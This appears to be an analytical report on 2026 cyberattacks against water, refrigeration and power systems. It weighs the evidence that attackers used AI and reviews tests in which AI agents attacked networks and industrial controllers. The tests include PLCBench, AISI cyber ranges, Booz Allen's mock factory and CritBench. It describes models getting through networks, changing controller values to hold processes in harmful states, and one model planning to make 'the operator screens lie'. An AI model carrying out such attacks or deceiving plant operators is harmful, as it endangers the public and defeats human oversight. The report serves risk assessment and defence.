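Damaging a freezer through its controller takes specialised knowledge, which AI can supply. In *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026), Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty says that the company used AI to recreate six months of manual research on one manufacturer's refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6 of computing. An Israeli incident responder told NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand such equipment quickly.

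Claroty's result makes it plausible that the attackers used AI, but it doesn't show that they did. The company had already done the research once, so its staff may have known what to ask and could recognise a correct answer. An attacker starting from nothing would probably need longer, though even a few days would be much faster than six months.

The attackers could also have got their knowledge another way. Earlier in 2026 an intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. Profero, the firm that handled the response, attributed the attack to a different hacking persona that works for the Iranian state. Help Net Security observes that sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing which command will wreck a compressor takes knowledge of refrigeration engineering. So people working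 for Iran apparently had some of that knowledge months before the French attack, and they might have learned it from a chatbot or from a refrigeration engineer.

The number of shops doesn't show whether the attackers used AI either, because attackers who know which setting to change on one type of controller can repeat the change at hundreds of shops with an ordinary script. Recorded Future has not determined whether AI played any part, according to Sabin, and the claim that it did remains an inference.

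### The attacks on American water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers interfered with the control systems of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that an operator in the town of Braham found on a Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the city asked residents to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. The plant was running again within a few hours. Plymouth lost communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations but ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services going, although Maple Plain declared a local emergency.

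The attacks extended beyond Minnesota. By 30 July utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, and in August the number rose to at least 12, according to Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure*. The attackers typically found a controller on the internet and changed its settings so that the operators could no longer monitor or control it. Some places lost water pressure and others flooded. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) explains that untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes when pressure drops. This risk was one reason for the boil-water notices that followed.

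At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several of its sites. This is more worrying than a lockout, which operators notice at once. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an FBI and CISA advisory updated on 22 July, just before the Minnesota attacks, described Iranian-affiliated hackers changing controllers' programs so that a system could become unsafe without setting off an alarm.

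US intelligence agencies assessed within days that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to several officials in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). CyberAv3ngers and another Iran-linked group later claimed responsibility, but those claims are weak evidence because CyberAv3ngers has an interest in taking credit. In The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026), the research group DomainTools Investigations describes CyberAv3ngers as the publicity arm of the Revolutionary Guard's hackers, which posts screenshots and taunts to magnify the effect of their attacks. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency named no country or group in the public notice they issued on 30 July.

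No public evidence shows that the attackers used AI, and the known facts can be explained without it. CISA has said that Iranian-linked hackers look for exposed devices and try default passwords. CBS News' *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant* compares this to searching for unlocked doors.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has given the best account of how CyberAv3ngers works. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) relates that the group spent 18 months renting more than 65 servers and equipping them with commercial engineering software. It needed no custom malware, because intruders can use the same software that engineers use to program controllers. On one day in November 2025, nine of the servers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organisations in a coordinated sweep.

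These findings offer an explanation for the scale of the July attacks that doesn't require AI. People who had prepared for a year and a half, using a decades-old kind of automated scanning, could plausibly hit 30 poorly protected water systems in a weekend. Unit 42 describes hackers working by hand once they were inside a controller. They could still have used AI to prepare, since an operator can type a command that a chatbot suggested. But if AI did help, it may have added little to what the group could already do.

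### The British power plant

In the same month, a power plant in Britain shut down for four days after a cyberattack, the Telegraph reported on 22 August. The government confirmed that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" and said that the wider energy system was never at risk, according to The Irish Times (2026). The government didn't name the plant. The National Cyber Security Centre had apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power-station operators, which would fit a plant too small to fall under the usual rules.

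Officials still took the attack seriously enough to brief the heads of energy companies and write to firms with advice, according to The National's *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (2026), which identifies CyberAv3ngers as the suspected attacker. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Axios he had "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents. People familiar with the British attack told reporters it targeted programmable logic controllers, as the American ones did. Unit 42 later found that CyberAv3ngers had been targeting British water and energy organisations, which makes the suspicion more credible but doesn't prove that the group attacked this plant.

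Almost everything else about the case comes from the Telegraph's report, as SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026) points out. Dragos's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, warned there that another country could stage such attacks to look Iranian. He said "It's probably Iran," but thought "probably" wasn't good enough in geopolitics.

It is uncertain who attacked the British power plant, and unknown what part, if any, AI played. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the intelligence agency GCHQ, noted in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) that nobody has said publicly how the attackers got in. News reports often mention the shutdown together with the AI-written Siemens scripts because the two became public within four days of each other, but that timing is the only public link between them.

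### The ZionSiphon malware

ZionSiphon is malware designed to attack water treatment and desalination plants in Israel. The security company Darktrace analyzed it in the first half of 2026. It was meant to raise chlorine levels and push flow and pressure to their maximum, which could have hurt people. The version Darktrace examined could do neither, because a mistake in the code that checks whether it has reached the right target makes it delete itself.

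Even with the mistake corrected, the malware couldn't have raised the chlorine. The part meant to do this only adds text to a file, and the parts meant to communicate with controllers are incomplete. The only component that works spreads the malware on USB drives, which many ordinary malware writers know how to do.

Darktrace's published findings, as Help Net Security reports them, don't indicate who or what wrote ZionSiphon. Its impressive-looking but unfinished code might suggest a language model, but a careless or inexperienced programmer could leave the same gaps. ZionSiphon is better evidence for the argument that attackers lack knowledge of industrial processes. If an AI model did help with it, the model didn't supply that knowledge. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026), the industrial-security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, expects AI to supply it before long.

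### Attacks since September

Sabin lists several more attacks on physical equipment reported that autumn, but cites no direct evidence of AI in any of them. In October, American officials said they suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks that began in the summer and targeted freezers at military grocery stores. A wider wave of attacks on European industrial systems followed the French one in November. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials were investigating possible Iranian links to attacks on as many as 50 commercial ships.

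Between August and October, Recorded Future also saw servers linked to CyberAv3ngers scan or try to break into firewalls in six Middle Eastern countries. Such firewalls often separate industrial networks from the outside world, so the group may be learning to reach controllers that aren't directly on the internet. In late November the company found active servers "primed for use", but saw no new targets.

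AI agents that attack with little supervision have also become more common. Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running one such open-source agent on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November. The FBI warned in November that criminals were using it. Recorded Future recovered records from one exposed server, on which the agent had issued about 7,000 commands and reported 54 findings. Some of the servers may belong to professional security testers, and only about one in six stayed online for the whole month. The count also doesn't identify any attack on a utility. It does suggest that software for autonomous attacks is now easy to obtain. Such software was much harder to obtain when the Monterrey attacker was directing Claude by hand.

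The United States and Iran were at war for much of 2026, so a rise in attacks is poor evidence that AI is helping attackers. Tufts thinks the conflict has driven the increase more than AI has, and says the Iranians have "taken the gloves off". Mueller says Nozomi has seen more probing of industrial equipment but finds it hard to tell how much of it is due to AI. But a group motivated by the war can also use AI to learn how to attack.

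### What would settle the doubtful cases

| Target | Role of AI | Physical effect | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | Documented: Claude explored the network, wrote the tools and tried passwords | None known | Gambit and Dragos, from recovered files |
| Siemens controllers in the US | Asserted: AI wrote the attackers' scripts | None reported | NSA and four other agencies |
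| French supermarkets | Inferred: AI may have explained the equipment | Fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food | An Israeli incident responder and Claroty, in Sabin |
| US water systems | No public evidence | A plant outage, lost pressure, flooding | No specific claim |
| British power plant | No public evidence | A four-day shutdown | No specific claim |
| Israeli water plants (ZionSiphon) | No public evidence | None; the malware fails | No specific claim |

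Investigators will rarely be able to tell from a victim's equipment whether AI helped an attacker, though they can learn a lot from it about how the attacker got in and what changed. A controller records the same command whether the attacker got it from a chatbot, a manual or a colleague. Activity too fast for a person might point to an autonomous agent, but it might also come from a simple script.

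The most useful evidence is therefore on the attackers' side. In the French case, AI companies could check whether accounts connected to CyberAv3ngers had asked about those refrigeration controllers before 11 October, and whether the answers matched the changes in the shops. A match would come close to proof. If the group ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no company would have a record, and investigators would need the servers themselves. This may be possible, since Gambit recovered such material in Mexico and at least one of the servers that Unit 42 traced to CyberAv3ngers was still active at the end of November.

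To show that AI wrote the Siemens scripts, the agencies could publish samples with the prompts that produced them, or have an AI company confirm that its model wrote them. The style of the code wouldn't be enough, because AI learned to write code from people, who now also copy code from AI. For ZionSiphon, an earlier draft or the programmer's chat history would be better evidence than the finished program.

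Judging AI's role in the American water attacks and the British shutdown would require basic facts that aren't public. Outsiders don't know which British plant was shut down or how the attackers got in. Minnesota law makes reports of individual cyberattacks nonpublic, according to Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* (2026), so most of the affected systems there remain unnamed. Investigators may already know more about AI's role than they can publish.

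Even a complete set of prompts would show only that attackers used AI, not whether they needed it. To estimate how much it helped, investigators would have to compare the prompts with what the attackers already knew, or with how long the same group had taken to learn similar equipment without help. The Monterrey files come closest to allowing that comparison, because the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of control systems before Claude pointed one out.

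## What tests show AI models can do to industrial controllers

Laboratory tests give a better idea of what AI models can do to industrial controllers than the Monterrey case, where the attacker using Claude never got past a login page to reach the utility's controllers. During 2026 researchers let AI models attack simulated company networks, a miniature factory, and real controllers connected to simulated tanks and heaters. The best models often succeeded, but most of the tests left out the staff who would be watching a real plant, and several gave the model access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

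### Getting through the network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Its Cooling Tower range is built around operational technology, but a model must also get through ordinary office systems. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck on the office-network sections and failed to complete the range, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking control systems. The same model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in three of ten attempts. AISI thinks that attack would take a person about 20 hours.

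In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The result shows that the model could complete Cooling Tower, but ten attempts are too few to show how reliably, since a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could plausibly have produced three successes.

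Both ranges are also easier to attack than a real utility. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. The model is not penalized for actions that would set off a security alert, whereas a real intruder who sets one off may lose all their progress.

AISI also estimates how fast models are improving at hacking. It measures a task's difficulty by how long an expert would need to do it, then finds the longest tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these were tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI couldn't tell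 whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

These estimates come from self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which don't measure skill with controllers. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models completed nearly all of those six, so the tests had become too easy to measure those models. AISI had also limited how much text each model could process, which lowered the scores. METR, a research group that tests models on many kinds of longer software tasks, found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months.

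AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI had delayed Astra's release in August because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

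Zero Energy simulates the office network of a research company. The goal is to take over the administrator account for the research systems. The network has automated security software and no planted route to that goal. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

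Zero Energy had no industrial controllers, but it tested the part of an attack that Mythos Preview had failed at in April. A model that can get through a well-built office network has a better chance of reaching the systems behind it.

A set-up error made the test easier than AISI intended. The models could reach protected internal services from the start without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login details. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies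 Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

The test included no security team, and how much that matters depends on the victim. For a small water company with nobody watching its network, the test was more realistic than its caveats suggest.

### Crossing into a factory

Booz Allen's October test ran from the edge of a network to moving machinery. The consultancy built a mock manufacturing plant in its Virginia laboratory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, control-room software, a motor and a robotic arm. It gave the AI models the network's boundaries but no code or engineering documents. The models met all eight of Booz Allen's goals, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

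Help Net Security reports that one model took just over 16 minutes to break through the outer defences and start operating among the control systems. In another run, a model found that one server had open connections to 14 industrial devices, including every controller it had identified. It recognised that it could send commands to them while making "the operator screens lie". In the last test, a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it.

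The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer could have done, but a single run combined work that would usually keep several specialists busy for days. In one run, a local setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. Firewalls and separated networks slowed or blocked other actions, though the models often found another route.

Moving an arm once, with a person's approval, is a physical effect but not a sustained one. Booz Allen sells AI-based cyber defence, so it gains from an alarming result. InfoCom reports that the company used two leading models but wouldn't name them, which makes the test hard for others to repeat.

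### What happens at the controller

PLCBench, published by Zhou and colleagues in August 2026, is the most informative test of what a model can do once it reaches a controller. It uses four commercial controllers from different manufacturers, each connected in turn to four simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a heated mixing vessel and a set of four linked tanks. Five models each attempted every combination three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

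The agent received the controller's address, a description of the process and a harmful goal, and had to work out the rest. To succeed, it had to keep the process in a harmful state for 30 seconds. Zhou and colleagues judged this from separate recordings of the process, not the agent's own report.

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 240 | – |
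| Found the controller's service | 191 | 49 |
| Read valid data | 142 | 49 |
| Changed a value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value relevant to the process | 137 | 4 |
| Disrupted the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

Most of the runs that stopped did so either before the agent could read anything or after it had changed something important. Almost none stopped in between. An agent that could read from a controller could nearly always write to it, because the researchers had left the controllers writable.

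Almost all the runs that failed early involved two of the four controllers. On one, all 60 runs found the service but only 12 read data. On the other, only 12 runs found the service. Only GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever read data from either. To see how much the variety of equipment mattered, Zhou and colleagues reran the four processes on a software controller with one common interface. All 60 runs changed a relevant value, and half then held the harmful state. Unfamiliar equipment therefore delays an attacker, but only until someone works out how to communicate with it.

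The later failures occurred because the process and its control program counteracted the agent's changes. In the hardest test, which used four linked tanks, an agent had to keep one tank more than 85 per cent full while holding another between 45 and 60 per cent. Only 11 of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value managed it. The single tank was much easier, and 25 of 34 runs held it at a harmful level. That level also began at 85 per cent, but the control program's emergency response was designed to prevent an overflow and started only at 90.

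Giving the agents extra process readings and recent trends raised the number of successes from 38 to 57 in 90 matched runs. A real attacker might get similar information by breaking into the control-room software, as the models in Booz Allen's laboratory did.

The overall success rate was 31 per cent, but results varied widely between models. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, or 79 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 15, Kimi K2.7 in nine, Sonnet 5 in eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five, for a combined rate of 19 per cent. Some of these four models' failures may have been refusals, which count as failures in PLCBench, so the scores don't measure ability alone.

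Once GPT 5.5 had changed a relevant value, it held the harmful state in 38 of 40 runs. This weakens the argument, based on Maschmeyer's trilemma, that control is the hardest thing for an attacker to improve. For the best model tested, learning to communicate with the controller was a bigger obstacle than controlling the process. GPT 5.5 still wasn't fully dependable, since it succeeded in all three attempts for only nine of the 16 combinations of controller and process.

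PLCBench used real controllers with simulated tanks, and no operator was on duty to notice a tank filling up. It doesn't measure damage to equipment or effects on a whole plant. A harmful state that lasts 30 seconds is also far less serious than the poisoning of a town.

An attacker can also try to break a controller's software instead of sending it ordinary commands. The security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack from one model of controller to another. The adapted attack worked, but its final stage cost more than $500 in AI fees, and an attempt to extend the attack ruined the device, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*. The researchers concluded that attackers would probably prefer easier methods for now. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) notes that Claude needed significant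 human guidance. PLCBench suggests that many attackers could skip this work, since the AI agents it tested did all their harm through the controllers' normal functions.

### Substations and the value of good tools

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested five AI models on 81 tasks involving electrical substations, which change the voltage of power and switch it between lines. The models studied configuration files in 30 tasks, analysed recorded network traffic in another 30, and interacted with software-emulated equipment in the remaining 21, for example by opening a circuit breaker. The strongest model was GPT-5.1, and all five are old by the standards of late 2026.

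The models read files well but had more trouble with live equipment. Without special tools, GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on reading files and 60 per cent on the live tasks. The models could use substation terminology, but they often tried to overwrite a status reading instead of changing a control.

Keppler and colleagues then gave the models ready-made functions for communicating with substation equipment. GPT-5.1's score on the live tasks rose to 98 per cent, and Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, went from 26 to 82 per cent. Much of the earlier shortfall therefore came from missing tools rather than a lack of ability. A skilled attacker could write such tools once and share them.

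Booz Allen found something similar when it ranked 18 models as attackers on a company network. Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. The ranking no longer held once Booz Allen paired Sonnet 5 with cheap additional software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Sonnet 5 also did poorly in PLCBench, succeeding in eight of 48 runs, but every model in that test used the same basic tools. The result may therefore understate what an attacker with better software could do with Sonnet 5.

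### Plans on paper

The Frenos study of October 2026 tested planning, and its numbers are easy to misread. Frenos gave ten models information about an industrial target, the access an attacker already had, the actions available and a goal. Each model had to arrange the actions into a plan, and Frenos used a simulator to check whether the plan would reach the goal. The models made 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan.

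Three frontier models succeeded in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent of attempts, while three others scored 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 per cent, according to Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) also attributes the two sets of figures to different models, so the lower scores do not come from a stricter test of the same plans.

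Such a wide gap between frontier models is surprising. The weaker three might have refused more often, handled the format badly or been worse at planning. Frenos hasn't named any of the models, so outsiders can't find out which of these explains the gap.

The models also received much of what a real attacker would have to discover. In Monterrey, Claude had to find the link to the control systems before it could plan anything, and then it had no working password. Yeni Şafak reports that some of the models' plans left out necessary steps or relied on access that the attacker didn't have. A beginner might miss mistakes like these that a competent person could catch.

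Frenos sells simulated attacks on industrial systems, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The study is still worth considering, since PLCBench and Booz Allen's test also suggest that good models can work out the steps of an industrial attack. But the 90 per cent figure shouldn't carry much weight by itself, because it measures the quality of a plan under generous conditions, and planning is only part of an attack.

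### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers whom a company refuses or bans can switch to open-weight models, so it matters how well those perform in these tests.

In the Frenos study, the best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2 per cent, slightly above the weaker group of frontier models, while the best American open-weight model scored 5.2 per cent. With good tools, Qwen3.5 came fairly close to GPT-5.1 on CritBench's live tasks.

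In AISI's 2025 tests of general hacking ability, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier, and AISI later measured a narrower gap. Help Net Security reports that Haigh now puts the gap at four to six months and expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI has been more cautious, saying that the narrower gap didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Astra has since made another.

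If a lag of four to six months holds, anyone with enough computing power could have the abilities shown in Zero Energy by about mid-2027. Few utilities could replace their controllers by then.

### From a test score to a real risk

GPT 5.5's 79 per cent is its success rate at a controller it can already reach, with nobody watching. To estimate the chance that an attack on a real plant succeeds, that figure has to be multiplied by two others:

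chance of reaching a controller × 0.79 × chance that operators don't step in.

Only the 0.79 comes from a test. The other percentages in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much they matter.

| Situation | Reaches a controller (assumed) | Succeeds there | Operators don't step in (assumed) | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defended plant | 5% | 79% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Same plant, perfect skill at the controller | 5% | 100% (assumed) | 30% | 1.5% |
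| Same plant, better skill at crossing networks | 25% | 79% | 30% | 5.9% |
| Controller on the internet, few staff | 90% | 79% | 60% | 43% |

An AI model with the same test score could have a 1 per cent chance of success at one plant and a 43 per cent chance at another. At the well-defended plant, even a perfect score on PLCBench would make little difference, because the attacker rarely reaches the controllers. Better skill at crossing networks would raise the risk there fivefold. For a utility that has taken its controllers off the internet, the Zero Energy result is therefore more worrying than a higher PLCBench score would be.

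A 1.2 per cent chance of success isn't negligible if an AI agent lets an attacker make many attempts with little effort. On these assumptions, an attacker who tried 500 well-defended plants would succeed at about six of them.

The calculation is too simple. It treats the chances as independent, but a plant that leaves a controller on the internet probably also has fewer people watching it. The 79 per cent is an average across controllers. GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 12 runs on one and in six of 12 on another. Every result in the table would be lower if the plant had physical safeguards that don't depend on the controller, or if the attacker had to maintain the harmful state for hours.

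Other simplifications make the risk look too small. GPT 5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model. PLCBench stopped each run after an hour, but a real attacker can come back the next day. A person could also steer the agent when it got stuck, and AISI says such help might have improved the Zero Energy results too.

### Adding defenders and human attackers

There is little evidence on how AI attackers fare against an active defence. Alias Robotics' *Operating cyber defense at AI speed* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network and a simulated military one. The attackers succeeded every time when nothing resisted them and, in some configurations, never succeeded against AI defenders. The document is a press release, and Alias Robotics sells the defensive system. The result makes it plausible that an active defence helps a great deal, but a vendor's own test doesn't show what would happen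 at a real utility.

There is also little evidence about uplift. AISI didn't measure it in Zero Energy. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* measured it by giving half its participants access to AI and comparing them with the other half. On three complete attack chains, the difference between the two groups was generally not statistically significant at any skill level.

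That doesn't mean AI made no difference, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect. The trial also used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and results from AISI's ranges suggest that models have improved a great deal since. But RAND's method is the right one, because a high score for an AI agent doesn't show whether people could have done the same without it. Most of the other tests didn't include a comparison with people working without AI.

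### The test that would settle it

A decisive test would begin outside a plant's network and end with a dangerous physical condition that lasts long enough to hurt someone. Human operators would be on duty, and the plant's independent safety devices would be switched on.

Much of what a realistic test needs already exists. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* reports that the SANS Institute, a security training body, prepared a working power-generation system with nearly 70 physical industrial devices for 16 teams to defend in NATO's 2026 Locked Shields exercise. The defenders' mistakes could throttle turbines or cut off power. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests AI models on real phones, databases and networks with their usual defences left on, without planting flaws or telling the model where to look. AISI plans to start some runs of the next Zero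 Energy test from outside the network.

The organisers of such an exercise could assign three groups of attackers at random: AI agents working alone, people with AI, and equally skilled people without it. The defenders wouldn't know which group they faced. Comparing the people with and without AI would measure uplift, and the agents' results would show whether an autonomous attack works against a staffed plant. Some defending teams should have only the resources of a small water company, perhaps one operator and no security staff, because results from a national power company wouldn't apply to a company that small.

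If attackers succeeded 10 per cent of the time without AI and 30 per cent with it, a test would need about 60 attempts from each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. That is far more than one exercise with 16 teams could provide. Even if defenders stopped all of 20 attempts, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

If people with AI did no better in tests than people without it, the security specialists would be largely right that old weaknesses matter more than new models. The case for regulating AI developers would no longer rest mainly on forecasts if tests showed that beginners could keep a thinly staffed plant in a harmful condition only with AI's help.

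The organisers would also need to make the test harder as models improve. The US Department of Energy's Stormbreaker tool does this for infrastructure scenarios by increasing the difficulty until the model fails. The organisers would have to repeat the whole exercise with new models too, perhaps several times a year. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, a later model from the same company, solved it in every run it finished.

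## How much harm attacks on water, energy and food can do

No cyberattack on water, energy or food is known to have killed large numbers of people. The worst have cut off electricity for hours, heat for perhaps two days and fuel for most of a week. Ordinary disasters have done far more harm. In February 2021 a winter storm knocked out power across Texas for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. Much of the difference is in how long the failures last. Utilities, shops and households all have some reserves, and people start to get hurt when a failure outlasts those reserves.

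Most of the older attacks did not use AI. They are still a good guide to severity, because a town suffers the same harm whether a person or an AI agent stops its pumps.

### Electricity and heat

Grids store very little electricity, so customers lose power the moment supply stops. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says in *Colonial pipeline outage in the United States underscores risks to energy supplies* that this is why people consider grids the energy systems most vulnerable to deliberate disruption. Spare generating capacity, alternative power lines and engineers who can operate substations by hand protect grids.

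Engineers limited the harm of a cyberattack in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, Russian state hackers broke into three regional power companies and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also ruined communications equipment at substations and swamped a call centre so that customers couldn't report outages.

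The companies restored power within six hours. Lee and Conway both helped investigate the attack. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, they credit the recovery to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually, and add that the companies lost their automation for almost a year. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the national power system as low, because the outage was short and reached a very small share of Ukraine's consumers.

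A year later, attackers hit a single transmission substation outside Kyiv. Parts of the city and its region lost power for over an hour, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report*. The outage was smaller, but the method was more worrying. Lee and Conway say malware did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes in 2015, and that the attackers could have reused it at any transmission substation with the same equipment. Shared equipment was therefore making attacks easier to repeat years before AI could help.

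Dragos later concluded that the 2016 attackers intended the outage only as a first step. They apparently tried to disable the devices that protect grid equipment, which could have led to physical destruction, but the attempt failed.

Destroyed large transformers can take two to four years to replace because manufacturers build them to order. A grid can usually cope without a few. In April 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility routed power around the damage and avoided a large blackout, though repairs took 27 days. An attack that ruined transformers at many substations at once could exhaust the spares and the alternative routes.

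Heating systems tolerate interruptions better than grids, since a building takes hours to cool. In January 2024 malware disrupted a heating company in the Ukrainian city of Lviv during freezing weather. Ukraine's security service told The Record that more than 600 households lost heat and hot water and that the company quickly restored both (*FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, 2024). Dragos, which analysed the malware, said more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for two days, according to CyberScoop. If each building had 50 flats, Dragos's figure would be 50 times the official one. Either figure would count as local disruption on the five-level scale.

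By mid-2024 Russian missiles and hackers had together cost Ukraine's energy sector $56 billion, The Record reported, and some people had scheduled power cuts of up to six hours several times a day. Known cyberattacks account for very little of that harm.

### The attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because the attackers wanted only to destroy.

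The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating. CERT Polska calculates that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked malware that would have wiped the computers.

A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's calculation doesn't support that claim about the power grid. The minister's figure matches the number of customers who get heat from the plant. They might have been in danger in that weather if the heating had stopped, but it isn't clear that wiping the plant's computers would have stopped it.

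The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that they reached the plant from a wind farm through a private mobile network the two sites shared, then used a factory-default password. They shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system and locked the staff out of the controllers.

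Although the staff thought a contractor had made a mistake, they recovered by resetting the controllers and reloading backups. They started while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. But CERT Polska found that the weakness in the mobile network was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad, so the same route could connect many otherwise unrelated sites.

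Investigators did find a file-destroying script that a language model had probably written, but it was at the manufacturing company, the only target that wasn't an energy company. The evidence for AI is an inference from the code's style. One part differed from the rest and had nonsensical comments that a person would be unlikely to write. The attackers also seem to have chosen the script's method of overwriting files for speed, yet it ran more slowly than overwriting everything would have. CERT Polska reports no such signs in the malware from the energy sites.

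### Fuel

A pipeline can be shut down for days before fuel shortages become unavoidable. Colonial Pipeline, which supplies 40 to 45 per cent of the fuel used in the eastern United States, shut down on 7 May 2021 after a ransomware attack. The company announced a full restart on 13 May, according to the Department of Energy.

The region had about 20 days' worth of petrol in stock. Since Colonial supplied less than half of the region's fuel, the stock could in principle have replaced its deliveries for more than 40 days. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021), lists other ways of keeping the region supplied: a smaller pipeline, deliveries by sea, and waivers that let truckers in 17 states drive longer hours.

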